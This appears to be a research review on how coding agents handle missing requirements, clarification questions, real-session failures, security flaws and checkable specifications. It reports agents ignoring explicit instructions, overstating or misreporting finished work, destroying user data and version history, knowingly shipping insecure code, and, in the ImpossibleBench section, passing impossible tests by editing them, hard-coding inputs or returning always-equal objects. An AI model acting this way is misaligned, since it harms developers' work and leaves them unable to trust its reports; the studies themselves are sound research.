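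Training may partly explain why models don't meet unstated requirements unprompted. *TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, points out that an agent may recognise such a requirement and still skip it, because training on test results doesn't reward untested behaviour and harnesses often instruct agents to change as little as possible.

The same weakness appears in tasks based on real work. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents on requests from researchers' own sessions. These requests often rely on earlier agreements and project files. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash satisfied 69.3% of the tasks when graders counted only the requirements for the delivered work and general professional standards. The share fell to 40.0% when they added requirements from the project's history and files.

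### Whether models notice a gap and ask about it

The agent can instead ask the user, but this works only if it detects that a requirement is missing, asks about it, and gets an answer it can use.

Models are fairly good at spotting gaps when told to look for them. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three incomplete versions of each of 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. They told eleven models and coding tools to ask for clarification. In their first replies, the models and tools asked about 77–87% of the key points, but identified only 54–66% of the missing technical conditions. Over a longer conversation, the share of conditions they recovered ranged from 39% for CodeLlama-70B to 95% for GPT5-Coder.

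In the same study, GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the incomplete tasks without asking questions, compared with 89.0% once the researchers had supplied the missing information. The gap is this large mostly because they had removed so much. GPT-4.1-mini did far better on Richter and Papadakis's weakened HumanEval descriptions, which kept their examples.

Models do much worse when they have to decide for themselves whether to ask. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half of them changes to large software projects and half database queries. Each task has three to five gaps that the agent can neither resolve from the project nor plausibly guess. One query, for example, has to count "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, who gives the missing information if the question targets a gap and otherwise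 replies that the question is irrelevant. The table shows how many tasks the models solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps they asked about.

| Model | Queries, complete information | Queries, must ask | Gaps asked about | Software, complete information | Software, must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
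| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

A task has 3.8 gaps on average, and the agent must resolve all of them, so a model whose questions cover only a third of the gaps will rarely succeed. The two GPT models usually went ahead on a wrong assumption, with no sign that they had detected a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 detected more gaps but did not always act on them. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

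Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. They rewarded it for each question that identified a missing requirement and for the share of missing requirements it found, and penalised irrelevant and repeated questions. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and training on software improved its questions about database queries, so it seems to have learned something more general than which details one kind of task tends to omit.

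### Choosing questions that matter

A model that asks about everything would find most gaps but would be tiresome to work with. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used programming tasks with a known list of necessary questions to measure how much of the list a model covered and what share of its questions were necessary. When four recent models could decide whether to ask, they covered only 14–32% of the list. GPT-5.5 covered 15%, though 59% of the questions it asked were necessary. ClarifyGPT, which bases its questions on differences between the outputs of sampled programs, covered 28% on average, but only 17% of its questions were necessary. Outputs can differ because one program has a bug, even if the request is clear.

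CONTRA starts from the question instead. A language model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume answer A and three that assume answer B, and the system runs all six on the same inputs. Let o_A(x) be the output that at least two of the three A programs give for input x, and define o_B(x) in the same way. CONTRA keeps the question only if

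o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x) for at least one input x.

In the duplicates task, the model might propose asking whether to keep one copy of a repeated number. Programs written for "yes" and "no" give different results for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so CONTRA keeps the question. The model might also propose asking whether the program should use a loop. Programs written for either answer return the same lists, so CONTRA drops that question.

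CONTRA partly avoids the problem of semantic collapse by making the model write programs for both readings, but the model still has to generate the question. CONTRA clearly improved the results, but with a limit of five questions per task, it covered only 38% of the necessary questions on average, and 45% of the questions it asked were necessary.

### How much the answers help

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested clarification on larger projects. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent reads the supplied material, asks a simulated client any number of questions, and then builds the software without further contact. The paper also tested two models under other arrangements. The table shows the share of projects that passed every acceptance test.

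| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Questions before and during coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

By asking questions before coding, the models recovered more than half of the performance they lost when requests were incomplete. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models in the main test, completed 67% of the projects. But all nine stopped asking early. On average, they obtained full information on only 34–54% of the requirements that the first request left out, even though the client knew every answer and they could ask as many questions as they wanted.

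In SWE-Clar, letting agents ask more questions while coding made the results worse. The researchers suggest that new answers kept changing the agent's understanding, so that it mixed outdated assumptions with current requirements. This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where gaps often become visible only once the agent has started work. On HiL-Bench's database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the task description. Both results make sense if exploring helps an agent find its questions, while half-written code makes the answers harder to use. The agents in SWE-Clar could inspect all the supplied material before they wrote anything. In that case, an agent should read the material, then ask its questions, and only then write code, although neither study tested that order on large existing projects.

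The client in SWE-Clar is also unusually helpful, since real users may not know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied how much this matters by removing information from real bug reports and having a simulated user answer questions from the original report. They counted a question as unanswerable if the original report did not contain the answer. Questions about things a user can observe, such as an error message or a version number, were usually answerable, but questions about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run, rarely were.

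They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant questions that users can answer. A separate coding agent received the answers and tried to repair the fault. It succeeded on 22.4% of 250 reports without any questions, and on 41.6% when given the original reports. It succeeded on 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. The difference is only three reports, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asked fewer questions, 3.0 per report compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable.

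When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, which removed most of the gain from asking questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the prompt with useless text, but their figures support this only weakly. The share of answerable questions fell from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop in success. GPT-5 nano had almost the same share, 33.9%, and its questions still raised success to 29.6%.

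### What a question costs the user

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes if they were working on architecture or security. Combining questions reduces the number of interruptions. In ClarEval, GPT5-Coder's questions tended to cover several missing details at once, and it needed 1.5 exchanges on average to clarify a condition. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to identify a second missing detail only after asking about the first, and needed 2.4 exchanges.

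As a rough rule, a question is worth asking if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the agent would otherwise guess wrong, q is the chance that the user can give the right answer, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose, with invented figures for p and L, that the agent would guess wrong 30% of the time and that a wrong guess costs two hours of rework. If the user certainly knows the answer, the question saves 36 minutes on average. If the chance is 37%, as for the questions in the CLARITI study, it saves about 13 minutes, which is roughly what the interruption costs. If the user doesn't know, as in the payment case, the question saves nothing, however expensive the mistake would be.

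Developers seem willing to accept some interruptions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. These are stated preferences, and the same developers might find frequent questions more annoying in practice.

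### Inferring or asking

Liu and colleagues want agents to find the missing requirements in the project and meet them before the user notices they were missing. Trinh and colleagues argue that some information exists only in people's heads, and that agents should stop and ask for it when they need it. The two benchmarks seem to support opposite policies because each group designed its tasks so that only its own remedy could work.

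In TiGanEval, the agent can find every requirement in the project, and the simulated owner does not know the ones that the request omits. If the agent asks about something the owner does not know, the owner says "I do not know" and tells it to find out from the project. In HiL-Bench, the reviewers rejected any gap that the agent could fill from the project. Neither benchmark can show whether asking or searching the project is the better policy overall, because that depends on where the missing information usually is. The 100 real sessions are the best evidence of this, and they suggest an almost even split.

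Some researchers think that existing code can supply most of what a request omits. *AfterVibe* (2026) found that agents could often rebuild features from short specifications, and concluded that people need to write down only the decisions that an agent cannot discover from the project. This division is sensible, but it relies on the agent to recognise which decisions the project has settled and which belong to the user. Agents in TiGanEval overrode a settled decision when they replaced a documented rule with one of their own, and agents in HiL-Bench made a decision that belonged to the user when they guessed a missing value.

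Many tasks need both remedies. An agent can learn from the logs that timed-out payments have usually gone through, but not what the business wants to happen when the provider cannot confirm a particular payment. The business might prefer to hold the order or to let the customer try another card. An agent would probably not think to ask about this without reading the logs first. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests agents on short, realistic requests, likewise proposes both targeted questions and inference from the project. It notes that users sometimes omit the intended behaviour because they are unsure of it themselves.

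If the agent investigates before asking, the user could also be better able to answer. The user in the payment case would probably approve a plan to pay again after a time-out, but would be unlikely to if the agent explained that most of those customers had already paid. TiGanEval is poorly suited to testing this, because its simulated owner must treat the agent's reports as unverified claims and answer from what the owner already knows, whereas a real user could check the logs.

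## What goes wrong in 20,574 real coding sessions

Benchmarks for missing requirements deliberately leave something out of every request, so they cannot show how often vague requests cause trouble in ordinary work, or how often an agent fails to follow a clear instruction. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for both problems in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories.

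About 14,800 of the sessions are chat histories that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory and published alongside their code. The rest come from an early release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors agreed to have their sessions logged. Some developers used an editor with a built-in agent, such as Cursor, and others used an agent that runs in a terminal, such as Claude Code.

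Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded 29,896 candidate episodes, with quotations. In a second pass, the model rejected nearly half of them, often because the developer had not complained or because the log did not show whether the agent had done the work. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

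The model then labelled the form and cause of each episode. The table shows how common each form was. About 30% of episodes have more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
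| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did work nobody had requested | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

### Vague requests and ignored instructions

In one session, a developer with a web page of trending memes asked "could we paginate?" The agent agreed to add pagination but built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the visitor scrolls. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. Both designs let visitors see all the memes, and the request did not specify any controls. Asking for numbered pages with a "next" button would probably have prevented the mistake. Tang and colleagues trace 44.1% of the misread-intent episodes to underspecified requests like this one.

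Another developer wanted a minimal change to a database, so that one column could hold empty values. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, such a change takes a single line (the names here are invented):

```
ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN phone DROP NOT NULL;
```

The agent expanded the change into a full migration workflow. A migration is a stored script that changes a database's structure, which teams use to repeat the change on every copy of the database. Many projects would want this workflow, but this developer had asked for a smaller change.

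Tang and colleagues attribute 73.7% of the constraint violations to a failure to follow a clearly stated instruction. This figure is less informative than it seems, because they define a constraint violation as a failure to follow a stated instruction. The label only means that the labelling model found no more specific cause, such as losing track of earlier messages. They attribute another 4.9% to the agent following its usual practice instead of the developer's stated preference. The more useful result is that 38.3% of all episodes involved a constraint that, according to the labels, the developer had already stated.

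Some of those labels are debatable. In the paper's main example of a constraint violation, an agent setting up passwordless login changed the cloud settings and destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. The quoted messages contain no earlier instruction to preserve the data, and the paper describes the constraint only as one the agent should have inferred once the loss became visible. The first deletion therefore looks more like a missed unstated requirement, and only the second attempt went against something the developer had said.

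### What clearer wording can fix

The model attributed 15.4% of all episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36.5% to an otherwise unexplained failure to follow a clear one. It could not determine the cause of another 26.9%. Even if vague requests caused all of those too, they would account for only about 42% of episodes.

Writing a more precise prompt gives a developer only limited control, because agents sometimes ignore what the prompt says. In the pagination case, the prompt lacked a piece of information, and adding it would rule out the unwanted program. In the database case, the prompt already contained the information, but the agent did not act on it. Some agents kept ignoring an instruction after the developer had repeated it several times, for example by asking for confirmation when told not to.

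Better phrasing helps a little, but even with the best of the four wordings that Tsuchida and colleagues tested, 22% of Claude Opus 5's sessions still contained a violation. They also cite an earlier experiment in which compliance did not depend on the length or structure of the instruction file, or on where a rule appeared in it. Another study they cite, Yang, He and Zhou (2026), included open-source projects whose rules required an agent to refuse to contribute. None of the four models complied, even when the prompt contained the exact text of the rule. An agent that has just received a task may be especially unlikely to follow a rule against doing it.

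*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance without relying on complaints. The researchers collected instruction files from 268 real repositories, along with the changes that agents made while those files were in force. A language model wrote a small script for each instruction to check whether a change complied, which let the researchers test 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied. Compliance was usually all or nothing, since agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

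If the split is real, compliance depends mostly on the instruction, and a developer could find out from a few changes which instructions the agent ignores. However, half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, so they were likely to score 0% or 100% by chance. When Voria and colleagues kept only instructions that applied to at least five changes, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%. Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. In a manual check of 94 scripts, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a file name, as a requirement. A script with this error would probably report a violation every time, so agents may have followed some of the instructions that were scored as never followed. Other scripts reported compliance when they found nothing relevant to check, which inflates the scores.

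Developers may get better results by putting lasting constraints in an instruction file instead of a chat message. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents several rounds of requests, compliance with rules from user messages fell much more over the rounds than compliance with rules from the project's files.

### Editors, command lines and the trend over time

Developers objected more often in editors than on the command line. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Constraint violations made up a larger share of the command-line episodes, but multiplying the rates by the shares gives roughly 4 violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. The command-line share was higher partly because users there seldom complained about faulty code.

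Agents damaged the code or some other part of the system in about 9% of all episodes. The damage spread further when the agent ran on the command line than when it ran in an editor. In editors, 84% of the damage was confined to the code the agent was working on, compared with 59% on the command line. Another 31% of the command-line damage affected the wider project, such as its version history, and 8% reached systems outside the project, compared with 2% in editors. Nearly all of the damage was easy to reverse, and only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

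The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so these comparisons do not show that the interface caused the differences. Within the SpecStory data alone, constraint violations still made up a larger share of command-line episodes (44.8%) than of editor episodes (32.3%).

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month. Better models are a likely reason, but command-line sessions, which have a lower rate, also became more common. The share of episodes with faulty code fell, while the shares with constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports rose. Only the rise in constraint violations was statistically significant within both the editor and command-line groups. Because the overall rate was falling, this rise shows only that constraint violations improved more slowly than other problems, not that agents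 broke more rules. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests, while obeying a developer's constraints and reporting honestly are harder to measure and reward.

An inaccurate self-report can also hide a violation. In 27.6% of episodes with an inaccurate self-report, the agent had also violated a constraint, for example when it claimed to have met a condition that it had not. One developer asked an agent to verify that every part of a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten items were done, but the developer's next attempt to use the feature failed because the database lacked a required column.

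### What the logs miss

The study cannot count failures that developers fixed without comment or never noticed. A developer who spots a small coding error in an editor may just correct it, but one whose instruction the agent has ignored is more likely to complain. The results therefore probably understate the share of faulty code and overstate the share of constraint violations. The study also does not count an episode if the agent corrects its own mistake before the developer objects. This explains much of the finding that, of the failures known to have been fixed, the agent fixed 91.5% only after the developer objected.

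The cause labels are among the least reliable parts of the data. They matched the experts' agreed labels in 72% of a sample of 100 episodes, compared with 84% for the form of the failure. The two experts, working separately, agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, so causes seem inherently hard to judge. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they found a similar number of episodes and similar proportions of each form. The figures are therefore reliable enough to show that ignored instructions are a major problem, but not precise enough to show whether they are exactly twice as common as vague requests.

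All the sessions come from public repositories whose developers chose to share their logs, so sessions from company projects may look different. The data end in April 2026, before the release of the strongest current agents.

### How much agent-written code developers keep

SWE-chat has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Baumann and colleagues found that developers committed 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote, meaning that they saved them to the project's history. Developers deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it. In the April 2026 release, developers had committed 44.3% of agents' lines. Agents have probably improved, but the sample also changed, with over three times as many repositories and a smaller proportion of Claude Code sessions.

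Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Tang and colleagues found a far lower rate of pushback on the command line, 0.051 episodes per message, partly because the two studies count different things. Baumann and colleagues include messages in which the user supplies missing information or redirects the work, so their figure measures how much steering agents need rather than how often they fail. Tang and colleagues count only cases in which the agent clearly failed, and they combine several complaints about the same problem into one episode.

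SWE-chat probably makes agents look better than they are. *AgentLogs* (2026), a larger collection of sessions on GitHub, notes that SWE-chat favours successful outcomes because a session enters the data only if the developer commits its log. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the data may miss sessions in which users abandoned all the agent's work. SWE-chat could also make agents look worse by counting code as deleted when it had reappeared elsewhere in a different form, but this error seems small. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 had left no trace in the commit.

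In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. The share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote part of the code themselves. The code may have been better, or the developers may have looked at it less closely.

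The security results suggest that closer scrutiny would have been worthwhile. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which searches code for known insecure patterns, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when developers and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when developers wrote everything. The sessions may have involved different kinds of software, which could explain part of the difference.

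### Security as an unwritten requirement

People who ask for an app rarely say that strangers must not be able to read its users' data. An app without this protection can still do everything they asked for, so they may never notice that it is missing when they try the app out.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied what agents do about such requirements. They collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds apps from descriptions. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each. They randomly sampled 200 of the 984 web applications that were publicly online. AI agents audited each one using four combinations of agent and security instructions, and two of the researchers confirmed every flaw they counted.

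The researchers found 1,186 flaws, and 91.0% of the applications had at least one. They rated about two-thirds of them high or critical in severity. The most common type was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not be able to, and it affected 64% of the applications. The study has no comparable sample of human-written applications, so it does not show whether vibe coding makes these flaws more common.

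Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5% of the flaws to what they call hidden security rules, which a safe program must follow but the user's request doesn't mention. One such rule is to check outside text before displaying it on a page, since it may contain malicious code. Another 14.7% came from designs that suited a demonstration but not real use. In 9.3%, the agent had added a protection in one place but not everywhere it was needed. One agent wrote a check for access keys and applied it to a new part of the program, but left 11 existing functions open to anyone. Another 4.2% came from temporary shortcuts that the agent never removed. One login page accepted any registered email address without a password, with a note in the code to add the password check later.

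Only 0.8% of the flaws came from a user's explicit request for something insecure. This figure and the one for hidden rules are uncertain because the researchers worked from the code, its history and its comments, and usually could not see what the user had asked for.

They then tested whether different prompts would have prevented the flaws. They chose 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent build the same feature again. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write. Every other condition changed one thing, and none of the prompts mentioned the flaw. The table shows how often the same or a similar flaw returned across three runs per flaw in each condition.

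| Condition | All 70 flaws | 22 flaws from hidden security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Added a set of security instructions to the agent | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 36.4% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% | 40.9% |
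| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% | 24.2% |

Mentioning production worked better than giving a page of technical detail. The phrase names no security rule, but it sets a standard for the program, and the agent can apparently supply many of the requirements that come with it. The detailed prompts described the feature more precisely but did not rule out insecure ways of building it. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that the detail made the agents follow the request more literally and use less of their own judgement about security. The technical instructions may also have steered the agents towards the original, flawed design. In either case, describing the feature more precisely did not make the code more secure and may have made it less so.

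Asking the agent to review its changes made little difference. Flaws were not always due to a lack of knowledge. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness stop an agent from finishing until the risks it has identified are resolved.

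## Replacing the prompt with a specification that can be checked

A harness can reject a faulty program only if it has something to test the program against, and a request in ordinary language rarely provides that. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) therefore proposes that models first translate the request into a specification that software can check. Lahiri works at Microsoft and was also on the team that wrote postconditions for the duplicates task. The article describes specifications ranging from single tests to complete descriptions. The first three rows of the table illustrate this range with a function that returns the largest number in a list.

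| Type of specification | Example | How software uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [3, 7, 5] must give 7 | Runs the program on this input |
| Contract in the program's own language | The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Evaluates the condition whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition, for every non-empty list | Tries to prove that it holds for all inputs |
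| Restricted language | A description of the fields in a network message | Derives the program from the description |

Restricted languages give the strongest guarantee but have the narrowest use. In 3DGen, one of Lahiri's examples, AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a small language that can describe only binary data formats. A compiler then turns each description into C or Rust code that provably matches it. 3DGen has produced code for 20 network formats. The proof covers only the step from the formal description to the code, so a mistake in translating the prose would also appear in the code.

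### Tests and how agents get around them

Tests are the easiest of these specifications to produce, and many developers already let an agent work until its program passes them. The agent can then write code that passes the tests without serving their purpose, as a Google model did in 2021 when it hard-coded the one positive test case for Woodall numbers. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this when there is no legitimate way to pass.

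One study took tasks from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In some tasks, one value was altered, so that a test required 3 where the right answer was 2. In others, two tests required different results for the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that obeyed could never pass.

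GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with an altered value. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote a special case for the tested input. To pass two contradictory tests, an agent could count how often the tests called its function and change the answer on the second call, or return an object that counts as equal to anything.

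Three changes to the setup reduced the cheating:

- **Stricter instructions.** On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, they lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When agents could flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate on the same SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
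- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

These rates show that an agent may put passing the tests ahead of following the description, even when told to do the opposite. They come from 2025 models and do not measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which usually have an honest solution. Agents that build other agents can also overfit to the sample cases they see.

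### Postconditions from a docstring

A postcondition covers every input, so a program cannot satisfy it by memorising a few answers. Endres and colleagues tested in 2023 whether language models could write postconditions from a function's docstring. One example comes from a Java mathematics library, where the docstring of a function promises a new line with its direction reversed. GPT-4 turned this into a condition that the program can evaluate:

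```
assert this.direction.negate().equals(returnValue.direction);
```

The returned direction must equal the original with its sign reversed. The function kept only about ten digits of the direction, so this condition failed and exposed the bug. GPT-4 had not received the bug report.

A useful postcondition has to accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. Endres and colleagues counted a condition as correct if a reference solution satisfied it on every test input. They then collected wrong programs for the same problem, mostly by having GPT-3.5 attempt it many times, and computed

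score = wrong programs that the condition rejects / all wrong programs.

A condition that is always true counts as correct but scores zero. The table shows GPT-4's results on the HumanEval problems with two prompts, one asking for a condition that captures the whole behaviour and the other for a condition that captures a single aspect of it.

| What the prompt asked for | Correct conditions | Problems with a correct condition among ten | Average score of correct conditions |
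|---|---|---|---|
| The whole behaviour | 63% | 88% | 0.85 |
| One aspect | 77% | 96% | 0.52 |

GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when each condition covered a single aspect of a program's behaviour, but such conditions missed about half of the wrong programs. In a sample of 900 of these conditions, 47% checked that the result had the right type, such as a whole number. Conditions with this check rejected only 27% of the wrong programs on average.

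On real Java projects, the generated conditions caught 64 of 525 historical bugs. The bugs and their fixes were public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

### Specifications that accept too much

Even experts can miss that a specification is too weak. Lahiri gives the example of a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to contain every element that occurs in both lists.

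Lahiri's method for finding such gaps needs only examples, so it can run before anyone writes the program. It takes an input with its correct output and checks that the specification accepts the pair. It then makes several altered copies of the output and computes the share that the specification rejects. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. If the altered outputs are [2], [ ] and [2, 5], GPT-4's specification rejects only [2, 5], while the corrected one rejects all three.

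The same gap appears in *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends property-based testing, in which software checks a general condition on thousands of random inputs. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that no element of the output is larger than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Lahiri's postcondition for the duplicates task accepts [4, 3, 1] as well as [1, 3, 4]. If specialists leave such gaps in examples meant to teach the method, ordinary users will probably leave more.

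### Building a specification step by step

In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) argue that models make mistakes because they have to write a complex specification all at once. Their system has the model write an outline first, then define its parts one by one, with a check after each step.

In one problem, a rectangular field contains empty cells and walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must determine whether a single bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to place it. Expecto handles the problem as follows:

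1. The model writes the outline. If the answer is yes, the position (x, y) must be valid and a bomb there must destroy all the walls. If the answer is no, no valid position may have this effect. The two conditions "valid" and "destroys all the walls" so far have only English descriptions.
2. The model defines "valid". Suppose it counts rows and columns from zero, as most programming languages do, and writes 0 ≤ x < n and 0 ≤ y < m for a field with n rows and m columns.
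3. Expecto inserts the example from the problem statement, a field of one cell that contains a wall, with the answer "yes, at (1, 1)". The definition now requires 1 < 1, which is false.
4. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, finds none. Whatever "destroys all the walls" turns out to mean, the specification contradicts the example. The model has to correct "valid" before it continues.

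Lee and Heo compared Expecto with the two prompts from Endres and colleagues. The table shows how many specifications met their standard, which was to accept all correct outputs and reject more than half of the wrong ones. For the Java methods, the standard was to accept every passing test and detect the known bug.

| Benchmark | Expecto | Whole behaviour in one step | One aspect in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
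| HumanEval with extra tests, 164 problems | 103 | 86 | 83 |
| Programming contests, 127 problems | 59 | 24 | 21 |
| Java methods with known bugs, 501 methods | 42 | 6 | 14 |

The wrong outputs for the first two benchmarks were correct outputs for other inputs. These are probably easier to reject than outputs that are only slightly wrong, so the specifications may be weaker than the figures suggest. The Java results support this suspicion, since for 401 of the 501 methods, Expecto's specification accepted all the correct behaviour but failed to detect the bug.

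On average, Expecto called the model 19 times per HumanEval problem and 27 times per contest problem, while a version that wrote the specification in one step called it about three times. Giving Expecto three examples per problem raised the number of acceptable contest specifications from 40 to 59. Much of the improvement came from information that someone had to supply, as it did with SpecFix, which rewrites ambiguous requests.

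### Specifications that allow only one behaviour

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a programming language in which people write only specifications. A language model writes the code, but only specifications that allow a single behaviour are acceptable. With the names changed, the function for the largest number in a list looks like this:

```
func largest(numbers: seq<int>) -> r: int
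requires |numbers| >= 1:
    r in numbers
    for n in numbers:
        n <= r
```

The list must contain at least one number. The result r must be in the list, and every number in the list must be less than or equal to r. The specification gives no method for finding r.

Let pre(x) mean that x is a permitted input, and let q(x, o) mean that the specification accepts output o for input x. The model has to prove two statements about the specification itself:

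- For every x, o₁ and o₂, if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) hold, then o₁ = o₂.
- For every x, if pre(x) holds, then q(x, o) holds for some o.

The first statement rules out ambiguity and the second rules out contradictions. To prove the first for the largest number, suppose the specification accepts both o₁ and o₂. Since o₁ is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds o₂, o₁ ≤ o₂. By the same argument, o₂ ≤ o₁, so they are equal. Without the line "r in numbers", any sufficiently large number would qualify and the proof would fail. The rule would also expose GPT-4's mistake about common elements, because that specification accepts both [ ] and [2, 3].

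The model writes the program and a proof that the program always produces the specified output. A conventional program called a verifier checks the proof, and the model cannot change the specification. Nobody then has to read the code to know what it computes, because every program that passes gives the same outputs.

Henniger and colleagues tested this on a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, both completed all 256 required proofs and implementations. The table shows the totals for the three programs, including one round of optimisation. It also shows the speed of two of the optimised programs.

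| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at list prices | $1,026 | $47 |
| Elapsed time | 21 hours | 33 minutes |
| Time to solve a set of hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.13 seconds | 47.8 seconds |
| Time to compress 4 MB of text | 0.63 seconds | 25.6 seconds |

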